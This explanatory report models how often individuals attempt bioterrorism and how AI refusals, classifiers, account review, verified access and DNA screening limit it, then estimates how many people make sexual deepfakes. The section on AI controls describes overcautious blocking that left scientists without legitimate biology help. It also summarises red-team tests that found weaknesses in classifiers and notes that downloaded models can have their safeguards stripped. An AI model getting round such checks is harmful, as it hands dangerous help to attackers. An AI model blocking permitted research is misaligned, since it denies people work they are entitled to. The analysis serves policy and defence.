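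*0.7 / (E × P)*

If 10,000 people are capable of destroying civilisation and each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 700 years. The risk of destruction reaches 1% after ten years. Making a hundred times as many people capable raises the risk as much as making each person a hundred times as likely to act.

Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years, as a rough guide to how many people might become capable. At the same yearly chance, that many people would reduce the median survival time to about 39 years. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms today, and that no existing technique could end civilisation. He also chose the values of *P* for illustration, so his model shows what follows from a given level of intent but doesn't help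 estimate that level.

By the same formula, Righetti's yearly risks give an even chance of an epidemic within about 460 years at 0.15% a year, or within 66 years at 1.05%. These figures are for an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, which is far more likely than the end of civilisation.

Sotos assumes that every attack succeeds and that one person's attempt does not affect anyone else's. The second assumption is doubtful because attackers imitate one another. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, told Gross that he expects many copycats after the first biological attack, especially among nihilistic people who now turn to mass shootings. Bostrom also thinks that a first attack would make the idea more prominent. The COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have increased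 interest in biological weapons within al-Qaeda or Islamic State, but a natural disease is a weaker example to follow than a successful attack. If Hansen is right, an estimate of intent that is accurate today would be too low after the first attack.

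## Controls on AI help with biological weapons

A control on an AI system can prevent only the harm that the AI would add. Researchers call the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI "uplift." If uplift is small, even a perfect control would leave most of the risk of a biological attack in place.

### How much AI helps

The largest laboratory trial comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that companies use to detect dangerous requests and answers. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making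 a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further, even when they didn't finish. But their confidence in the models declined over the eight weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

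Righetti, a co-author of this study, assumes a much larger effect in his model of bioterrorism. In his scenario with substantial AI help, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a known virus rises elevenfold, while the upper limit of the trial's estimate for the core tasks is 2.35 times. More capable systems might still produce the effect he describes, but those of mid-2025 apparently did not.

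Novices gained far more from AI on written and computer-based problems than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. These problems require knowledge, which a model can supply, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

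Most other trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies since 2023, including two laboratory pilots with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was too small for statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work. It was also designed to measure how much Beam would add to the help already available, and that difference could be close to zero even if both models helped a great deal.

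People with some training may gain more from AI help than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 supports this, reporting that the model made errors which knowledgeable testers tended to catch and others carried forward. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, although it says it cannot be fully confident of this.

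### Why rare attackers cause many false alarms

Suppose a billion people use AI and 100 of them want help with a biological attack. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 95 attackers and about a million innocent people. Only about one in 10,500 flagged people would be an attacker.

The classifier performs badly here because the base rate, the share of users who are attackers, is so low. If one user in a thousand were an attacker, about half of the people the same classifier flagged would be attackers. The assumption of 100 attackers is also high, since Righetti's intent rates imply about three would-be attackers a year worldwide. With three attackers, the classifier would flag about 350,000 innocent people for each attacker it flagged.

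A company can reduce false alarms by sending flagged cases to a second, more careful review. It can also narrow the categories that trigger the classifier, for instance by excluding questions about common illnesses. The table is based on the assumptions that narrowing removes 85% of false alarms without causing the classifier to miss any more attackers, and that the second review correctly identifies 95% of flagged attackers and clears 99% of flagged innocent people.

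| Screening | Innocent people flagged | Attackers flagged | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad classifier | 1,000,000 | 95 | 10,500 |
| Narrower categories | 150,000 | 95 | 1,600 |
| Broad classifier and second stage | 10,000 | 90 | 110 |
| Narrower categories and second stage | 1,500 | 90 | 17 |

These assumptions are optimistic. Many of the innocent people the first classifier flags will be virologists, whose questions look most like an attacker's, so a second stage would probably clear fewer than 99% of the innocent people flagged. Each stage also gives attackers another chance to pass as innocent.

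Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the company's classifier system flagged 0.38% of ordinary traffic and a newer one 0.05%. Attackers are so rare that nearly all of these flags must come from people who are not seeking weapons, though some of these people are presumably testing the safeguards out of curiosity.

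Both rates are shares of traffic, so they understate how many people a classifier affects. If flags fell at random, someone who has 1,000 exchanges with a model in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one flag at the lower rate of 0.05%. In practice, flags fall mostly on people who ask about biology, so a classifier with that rate can constantly interrupt a microbiologist while barely inconveniencing most users.

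Cunningham and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which a classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anything by itself. The system works only if the second stage is also automated, since no company could hire enough people to read a tenth of its traffic.

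Anthropic reviewed contractor chats in stages in 2026, after discovering that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an AI model searched the 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse.

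Most of the narrowing came from knowing who had written each transcript and why, which a company cannot easily learn about the general public. The result is also little evidence of how well the review would detect an attacker. About 50,000 people had access, and at the rates implied by Righetti's model, a random group of that size would contain a would-be attacker roughly once in 1,700 years.

### Refusals and classifiers

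A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers to check each exchange. These controls apply to every user, so the company doesn't need to identify attackers. But a scientist who asks for the same information as a terrorist loses access to it too.

How much these controls hinder legitimate users depends on which requests the company blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its classifiers could not yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones precisely enough. A less capable model, Opus 5, answered the blocked requests instead. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced narrower categories, which reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. People can now ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results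 and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic itself says this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem, because some legitimate and harmful projects involve the same work. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

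Safeguards on mid-2025 models stopped few people. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm. Later classifiers did better in tests. Anthropic paid people to attack one two-stage version, and they found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, after an average of 33 hours. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and found no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

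An extra 33 hours would not matter much to someone prepared to work on an attack for months, as the model by Clymer and colleagues implies. However, a hired tester can fail thousands of times without consequences, while an attacker who does so may lose their account or be investigated. Attackers may also lack the testers' skill.

Classifiers miss anyone who asks only questions that look like ordinary research. They also have no effect on someone who uses another company's poorly protected model, or who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

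### Account review and referral to police

A company must identify a particular person as a likely attacker before it can close their account or call the police. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports that several incidents involved uses that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how many people tried.

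Having few attackers should make this kind of enforcement easier, because investigators could pursue them all, but false leads also take up investigators' time. If each flagged person took ten hours to investigate, the million people flagged by the single broad classifier would require more than 5,500 full-time investigators. Adding the second stage would reduce that to about 56. Even then, they would investigate about 110 innocent people for each attacker, and a false accusation of planning a biological attack does far more harm than a refused request.

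Companies also close accounts by mistake. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and granted 1,700 of them, or about 3%. That could mean that most of the bans were justified or that mistaken bans are hard to overturn.

Account review also requires companies to keep and read conversations that many customers want kept private. Anthropic is introducing a system for businesses in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review, so an employer may be reviewing its own staff. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the system as a way to combine privacy with protection against misuse.

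Attackers can avoid review by opening new accounts or using someone else's access. In 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of the company's most capable models, Mythos Preview, without biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip.

### Verified access for researchers

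Some companies block help with advanced biology for the general public and restore it for researchers who verify their identity. This avoids much of the false-alarm problem, because the company looks for legitimate scientists, who are far more numerous than attackers and usually willing to identify themselves. Even a million life scientists would be only 0.1% of a billion users.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a similar programme that gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biological safeguards. It had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, when only organisations in the United States could take part.

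These controls burden researchers without access the most. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biologists and chemists will have to use its less capable Opus models for now. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some legitimate researchers, but the programme is open only to selected institutions with service agreements. Independent scientists and small laboratories may struggle to qualify even when their work is harmless.

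Verification can establish that someone is a biologist but not what they intend to do. If 100,000 biologists had access and attempted attacks at the rate Righetti assumes for PhDs, there would be about one attempt every 33 years. In his model, people with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI help, so the risk that remains in a programme that admits them is not negligible. Losing their anonymity might deter some of them.

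The programme also depends on how carefully applicants are screened. The 50,000 contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers had been hired through outside companies, many of which had weak screening. Anthropic later concluded that an attacker could probably have got one of these jobs.

### Screening DNA orders

A person who learns how to make a virus still needs physical materials. IFP, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most useful choke point, because almost every way to engineer a virus that could cause a pandemic depends on it and only a few companies and countries supply the more complex products. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy them. Both checks work whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

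U.S. law does not yet generally require DNA suppliers to screen orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate DNA synthesis. According to Congress Docket, the rules would be due one year after enactment. Suppliers' duties would include screening orders and customers and submitting to random tests in which testers pose as attackers, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. In July 2026 the bill was still awaiting action by a Senate committee.

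The bill would cover every company that sells to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed screening requirements in a draft Biotech Act. The European Parliament and national governments have to approve such proposals before they become law.

Screening may make legitimate buyers wait longer and supply more paperwork, especially if they study dangerous organisms. It would also miss attackers who already have suitable materials, work for an institution with a good reason to order them, or find a supplier that does not check. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current screening as uneven.

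IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers need to screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and argues that universal coverage is unnecessary if attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. At 80% coverage, an attacker who chose at random would have an 80% chance of reaching a supplier that screens, but one who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid screening even at 99% coverage. Which suppliers screen seems hard to keep secret, because suppliers have reasons to advertise their safety and customers learn what ordering involves.

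AI could also weaken the screening by helping people design dangerous sequences that do not resemble known ones. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* cites a study suggesting that suppliers could update their tools to catch most sequences disguised with current AI. It is uncertain whether they can keep up as design tools improve.

### How much experts expect safeguards to help

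No one can measure how many epidemics these controls have prevented, so the available estimates are forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and superforecasters, which Righetti also used. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

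The experts' estimates fell almost back to the original level when they assumed that governments required DNA screening and companies protected their AI models, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study. A full return, from 1.5% to 0.3%, would be an 80% reduction. The summary also reports that AI had already reached some of the specified capabilities, so the higher estimate was not purely hypothetical.

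These forecasts show that experts expect the two measures to work well together, but the forecasts depend on how thoroughly governments and companies would apply the measures. The forecasters have also been wrong about uplift. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, a group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% without it would finish the core tasks. The true figures were about 5% and 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that most of the group slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after seeing the results. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

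### Does a small number of attackers make control easier?

The small number of would-be attackers helps these controls work in some ways. Hardly anyone will campaign for the right to make biological weapons, so the controls are unlikely to lose public support as Prohibition did. A few attackers a year also cannot support an illegal industry. When governments restricted the ingredients of methamphetamine, producers could still make millions of dollars in sales by finding others, but a criminal who secretly sold DNA to terrorists would have almost no customers.

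But instead of a criminal supplier, an attacker may need only one careless DNA company or poorly protected AI service, which legitimate customers can keep in business. Strict access rules for researchers are practical mainly because relatively few people need advanced help with virology. If the same information were useful to hundreds of millions of people, blocking it would impose a far greater burden, even with the same number of attackers.

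The number of tolerable failures is also close to zero. Suppose a society would accept one epidemic caused by an individual or small group every 10,000 years, or a yearly chance of 0.01%. Righetti estimates a yearly chance of 1.05% with substantial AI help and no safeguards, so controls would have to prevent about 99% of these epidemics. He estimates 0.15% without AI help, so even then controls would have to prevent 93%. Controls on AI alone could not meet this standard, because at best they would return the risk to 0.15%. DNA screening could reduce the risk further, since it also affects attackers who don't use AI.

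Supporters of layered safeguards reply that no single barrier has to be nearly perfect. If each of three barriers stops 80% of the attackers who reach it, and they fail independently, the share who get past all three is

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%*

The calculation changes if some attackers can avoid a barrier. In the table below, classifiers and account review together stop 96% of the attackers who use a protected model. All attackers, whichever model they use, still have to get past DNA screening.

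| Attackers using an unprotected model | AI controls stop | DNA screening stops | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 80% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 95% | 0.7% |

Once a tenth of attackers use an unprotected model, perfecting the AI controls achieves less than improving DNA screening from 80% to 95%. These figures are invented, an attacker who gets through still has to succeed in the laboratory, and an unprotected model might be less helpful. But the comparison favours strengthening barriers such as DNA screening, which attackers cannot avoid by choosing a different AI model.

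Barriers can also fail together. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single setting turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, so account review could not make up for the missing filter. The company said this made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. It still judges the remaining catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse of its models to be low but not negligible.

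A malicious scientist at a respected institution could pass several barriers because of their job. It would help them get verified access, make suspicious questions look normal to an account reviewer, and convince a DNA supplier that the order was legitimate. Colleagues might be better placed than the people running these checks to notice that something was wrong.

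## How many people make sexual deepfakes

Surveys are better at finding people who make sexual deepfakes than people who plan biological attacks. Hundreds of people have told researchers that they made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. Survey estimates of how common this is range from 1% of adults to more than half of American teenagers. Outside estimates suggest that the websites that produce these images receive tens of millions of visits a month. Most of the sites are nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image.

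### What the surveys counted

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), the usual baseline, reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. In the survey, 1.8% said that since turning 18 they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of someone, and 1.0% said they had made one. The researchers asked first about digitally altered sexual images, then whether any were videos, and then whether the videos were deepfakes, so people who had made only fake photographs did not count.

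In 2026, Umbach and several co-authors published a second survey, of 7,231 adults in the United States, the UK and Australia. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% of them had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image of someone without permission. This survey counted photographs as well as videos.

Surveys of young people differ even more. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), from an American child-protection organisation, found that 2% of 1,200 people aged 13–20 (24 people) had made a deepfake nude of someone else. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) found that 55.3% of 557 teenagers had used a nudification tool to make at least one image. Most commonly they had made an image of themselves, so this is not a rate of abuse. *New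 research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* (Fowler) reports that nearly one in five of 1,314 teenagers had made sexualised AI images or knew someone who had. Because this figure includes teenagers who only knew someone, one boy whose whole class knows what he did could account for thirty of these answers.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
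| 16,693 adults in ten countries | Made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video | 1.8% |
| 7,231 adults in three countries | Made, shared or threatened to share an AI photo or video | 3.2% |
| 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Made a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Made an image with a nudification tool, including of themselves | 55.3% |
| 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Made sexualised AI images or knew someone who had | Nearly 20% |

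### Why the figures do not show a trend

The two adult surveys seem to show the rate nearly doubling in under three years, almost entirely because the second covered a different list of countries. It added the UK, where the rate was 6.1%, and dropped countries such as Belgium, where it had been 0.3%. The American rate was 2.6% in both surveys, while the Australian rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. Weighted by population, the combined rate for these two countries was about 2.6% in the first survey and 2.7% in the second.

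Even the American comparison is rough. Different companies ran the two surveys, and the second survey also counted photographs, which should have raised its figure. The samples, about 1,600 Americans in one survey and 2,400 in the other, were also too small to reliably detect a change of around one percentage point.

The share of people who report being victims depends heavily on what the survey question covers. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 14.1% of people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake or digitally altered images of them. In the 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% reported the same about deepfake videos. The 2019 figure is probably higher because the question also covered images that people had altered by hand. A real fall in abuse is less likely, because the tools became far easier to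 use between the two surveys.

In Steel's survey of young people in the US, 36.3% said that someone had made a naked AI image of them without their consent, compared with 6% in Thorn's. This gap is harder to explain by differences in definition. Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in Spain that put the figure at one in five.

Steel's figures may be too high because of how the survey recruited teenagers. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part, and their children may not be typical. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed, 264 gave an age outside the 13–17 range the survey company was supposed to recruit. Steel removed them, but with so many wrong ages, some of the remaining answers may be careless too.

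### Hidden makers and false confessions

People who make sexual deepfakes have reasons to hide it, while others may claim to have made one as a joke or because they misread the question. Roughly,

**reported rate = true rate × share of makers who admit it + share of people who falsely say yes**

Suppose the reported rate is 3.2%. If only half of the people who made sexual deepfakes admit it and nobody falsely says yes, the true rate is 6.4%. If everyone who made them admits it but 1% of respondents falsely say yes, the true rate is 2.2%. With both errors, it is 4.4%. False answers at that level would make a survey of would-be biological attackers useless, but here they change the result by about a third, so the survey still gives some idea of scale.

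Nobody has measured either error for sexual deepfakes. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) provides weak evidence of under-reporting for a related behaviour. Among 1,003 Americans aged 9–17, 3% admitted passing on someone else's nude images without consent, while one in six had seen or received such images. Under-reporting isn't needed to explain the gap if each person who passed on an image showed it to five or six others, and a single group chat could reach more people than that.

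One result from the 2026 adult survey suggests that some respondents may have invented their answers. People who said they had shared sexual deepfakes were more likely to report sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%), which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Among the 24 young makers in Thorn's 2025 survey, 74% had made images of women or girls, and nudification sites advertise mainly with pictures of women. Some of the answers may still be true, since some men may share fake nudes of male friends as a joke.

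### What website traffic can count

Website traffic can be measured without asking people to admit to making sexual deepfakes. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, identified 181 websites where people could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

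That does not mean 40 million people made sexual deepfakes. The total appears to add up each site's visitors, so someone who tried three sites would count three times. Many of the sites share an owner, and at least one sends its customers to another site to pay. The list includes general face-swapping, picture-editing and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably wanted something harmless. The traffic figures are estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites.

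On the other hand, the count leaves out phone apps, automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram, and any sites that the researchers could not find through ordinary searches and public posts.

ISD believes the market has grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in a month across 34 providers. But ISD counted only two-thirds more visitors across more than five times as many sites, so some of the increase may come from searching more widely. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates online deception, followed a more consistent group of ten leading nudification sites. They received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. Over roughly the same period, one of the best-known sites more than doubled its monthly traffic to 1.98 million visits, so some of its new users may have come from rivals.

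The ten busiest sites on ISD's list received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, five times the total for Indicator's ten. A few months of growth could not plausibly explain the difference. The two organisations were probably looking at different sites, and ISD's broader definition included general-purpose tools with large audiences.

Payments would be a better measure of serious interest than visits. ISD found that sites typically give new users one to five free images, then charge 10–50 cents per image or $10–20 for a monthly subscription. One site says it has paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, people who advertise it in return for up to 40% of the sales they bring in. If that is true, affiliates alone brought in at least $6.5 million, which would buy between 325,000 and 650,000 monthly subscriptions. But one person may have paid for many months, and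 the site has a reason to exaggerate when recruiting affiliates.

### From a survey rate to a national number

The UK has both a survey rate and an estimate of traffic, so the two can be checked against each other. At the survey rate of 6.1%, about 3.4 million of the UK's roughly 55 million adults have made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. In the 2023 survey, 1.8% of respondents had done at least one of these things, and 1.0% had made a deepfake. Applying the same proportion to the UK gives about 1.9 million adults who have made one since turning 18.

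ISD's figures show about 3.1 million visits from the UK to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Estimating the number of people from these visits requires five assumptions. There is little evidence for any of them, so the table gives a low, middle and high value for each.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK visits to the ten busiest sites in three months | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | 3.1 million |
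| Those sites' share of visits to all sites | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Visits by each person to each site they use | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Sites each person uses | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Visitors who make any image | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Makers who sexualise another real person without consent | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **People who made a sexual deepfake in three months** | **32,000** | **300,000** | **2.1 million** |

In the middle column, for example, 3.1 million visits to the top ten sites imply 5.2 million visits to all sites. Dividing by four visits per site and 1.5 sites per person gives about 860,000 people. Half of them make something, and 70% of those make a sexual image of someone else without consent.

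The middle estimate agrees with the survey only if about one in six of the 1.9 million people who have ever made a sexual deepfake made one in those three months. That is believable if most people try it a few times and stop, which Steel's survey suggests is how most teenagers use the tools. The high estimate contradicts the survey, because it exceeds the number of people who have ever made one. The low estimate would mean that fewer than 2% of those people made one in the three months.

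The survey and the traffic figures can therefore both be roughly right, but the traffic figures are too uncertain to confirm the survey. If the British rate were the same as the American one, there would be about 800,000 makers, and the middle estimate would mean that 38% of them had been active. The two sources also cover different people. Website visitors include children, whom the survey left out, while British users who connect through a VPN may be missing from the UK figures. People who use only phone apps or Telegram do not appear in the website figures.

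Even the low estimate implies that 32,000 people in one country made sexual deepfakes in three months. That is more than 10,000 times the two or three would-be biological attackers a year that Righetti's intent rates imply for the whole world.

### How demand grew as the effort fell

Sexual deepfakes first spread in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted videos with the faces of female celebrities. Making one took skill and patience. Early makers had to collect many pictures of their target, prepare them and train a model, according to *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026). Communities such as the MrDeepfakes website formed around this work. A study cited by Döring and Le (2026) found 611,000 public user profiles on the site but only about 43,000 forum posts, so most members probably came to watch videos rather than discuss how to make them.

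According to Indicator, by 2023 anyone with an internet connection and one photograph of a person could make a fake nude of them. Targets no longer had to be celebrities with hours of available footage, and girls in several countries found that classmates had made images of them. Many users do not need a specialised tool. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 ordinary face-swapping apps and found that 70% had no technical safeguard against putting someone's face on a nude body. Of the 24 people in Thorn's 2025 survey who said they had made sexual deepfakes, 70% had downloaded the app they used from their phone's app store.

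This looks like latent demand, which appears only when acting becomes easier. In a 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, 6.2% of adults said they had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities, while 0.6% said they had made it of ordinary people. Many people were apparently interested enough to watch deepfakes but not to make them. In the 2026 survey, 18% of respondents, including 29% of men, had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. Some of these viewers might make their own if it were as easy as watching, as the surge in requests to the chatbot Grok in early 2026 suggests. But many would not, since viewers, particularly women, often reacted with disgust at the creator or sympathy for the person shown.

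Greater awareness and more realistic images may also have contributed to the growth, along with the reduced effort. In the 2023 survey, about 72% of people had never heard of deepfake pornography or knew only the phrase, so some may have had the skill to make it but never thought of doing so. Advertising has since spread the idea. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. The images also became more realistic as the tools became easier to use.

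The unchanged American rate is some evidence against the view that demand has risen sharply. Simple tools were only starting to spread in mid-2023, so if demand had risen that much, a survey published in 2026 should have found many more people who had ever used one. Growth among teenagers would not have shown up, because both surveys covered only what people had done since turning 18. More people may also have made images but been less willing to admit it as making them became a crime in more places. It is impossible to tell from the surveys whether these explanations are right or whether use among adults really did not grow.

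### What makers say they want

In the 2026 survey, the most common reasons people gave for making sexual deepfakes were experimenting with the technology or showing off. The most common reason for sharing them was for fun or as a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they wanted money. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners.

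Young people who had made sexual deepfakes gave Thorn similar reasons, including sexual curiosity, revenge and pressure from friends. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) includes accounts from people who make sexual content with AI, some of whom had depicted real people without consent. Experimentation is part of the appeal, as the title suggests.

Motives appear darker on public forums. ISD analysed about 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms and concluded that power and control were stronger motives than sexual gratification. Some people on the message board 4chan asked others to make the images as humiliating as possible. One wanted pictures of a teacher so that she would lose her job. People who fulfilled requests were admired and called "wizards", which gave them a reason to continue even if they had no interest in the victim.

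These sources reach different kinds of people. Someone who posts a request in public is more likely to want an audience, whereas 27% of the makers in Thorn's survey had never shown their images to anyone. Survey respondents may also describe cruelty as a joke because it sounds better. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) used interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia to examine how perpetrators justify and play down what they did.

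If curiosity and jokes are the main motives, many makers might give up if a tool blocked the request, charged money or took an hour to learn. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner has more reason to look for another tool. These obstacles could therefore stop a large share of makers but prevent a smaller share of the worst abuse. Stopping casual makers would still prevent serious harm, because an image made as a joke may hurt the person in it just as much.

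A stated motive is only a rough guide to how hard someone will try. A teenager may spend hours on a prank, and an angry ex-partner may give up after one failed attempt. Better evidence would be how many people pay once their free images run out, or look for another site when the first one stops working. Nudification companies could count the people who pay, but they have little reason to publish the number.

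## What bans and blocking have done to sexual deepfakes

Since 2024, new laws, lawsuits, site closures and restrictions on a popular chatbot have tested how easily obstacles deter both casual makers of sexual deepfakes and the more committed people who post on dedicated forums. Researchers have measured only some of the results.

### Whom the laws cover

Laws against sexual deepfakes can apply to people who make the images, people who share them, companies that supply the tools, and platforms that host the images. The table shows which of these groups five of the main laws cover.

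| Law | Who has to obey | What it forbids or requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Sharers, platforms | No sharing or threatening to share; platforms must remove illegal content they know about | Platform duties in force by mid-2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sharers, platforms | No publishing without consent; platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | Signed May 2025; removal duty from May 2026 |
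| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Makers | No creating images without consent, or asking someone else to | Offences in force February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Makers, toolmakers, platforms | No supplying nudification tools; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Became law April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Toolmakers | No offering AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

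Laws against making sexual deepfakes are the most likely to face more offenders than police and courts can handle. The middle estimate from website traffic was that 300,000 people in the UK made a sexual deepfake in three months. If that is right, 1,000 prosecutions a year would reach at most one maker in 300. Many victims know the person responsible, which should help the police in individual cases. But such a law probably has to work mainly by convincing people that making these images is a crime.

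There are far fewer toolmakers. Shared icons, servers and contact addresses suggest that many of the 181 websites on ISD's list have the same operators. But many of these operators are abroad or anonymous. ISD could identify only 14 companies behind the sites, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service were under Estonian law.

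Some operators seem to pay little attention to such laws, judging by their response to an older British rule. Since July 2025, pornography sites available in the UK have had to check that their visitors are adults. In April 2026, ISD could open 163 nudification sites from the UK, and only two of them made this check.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

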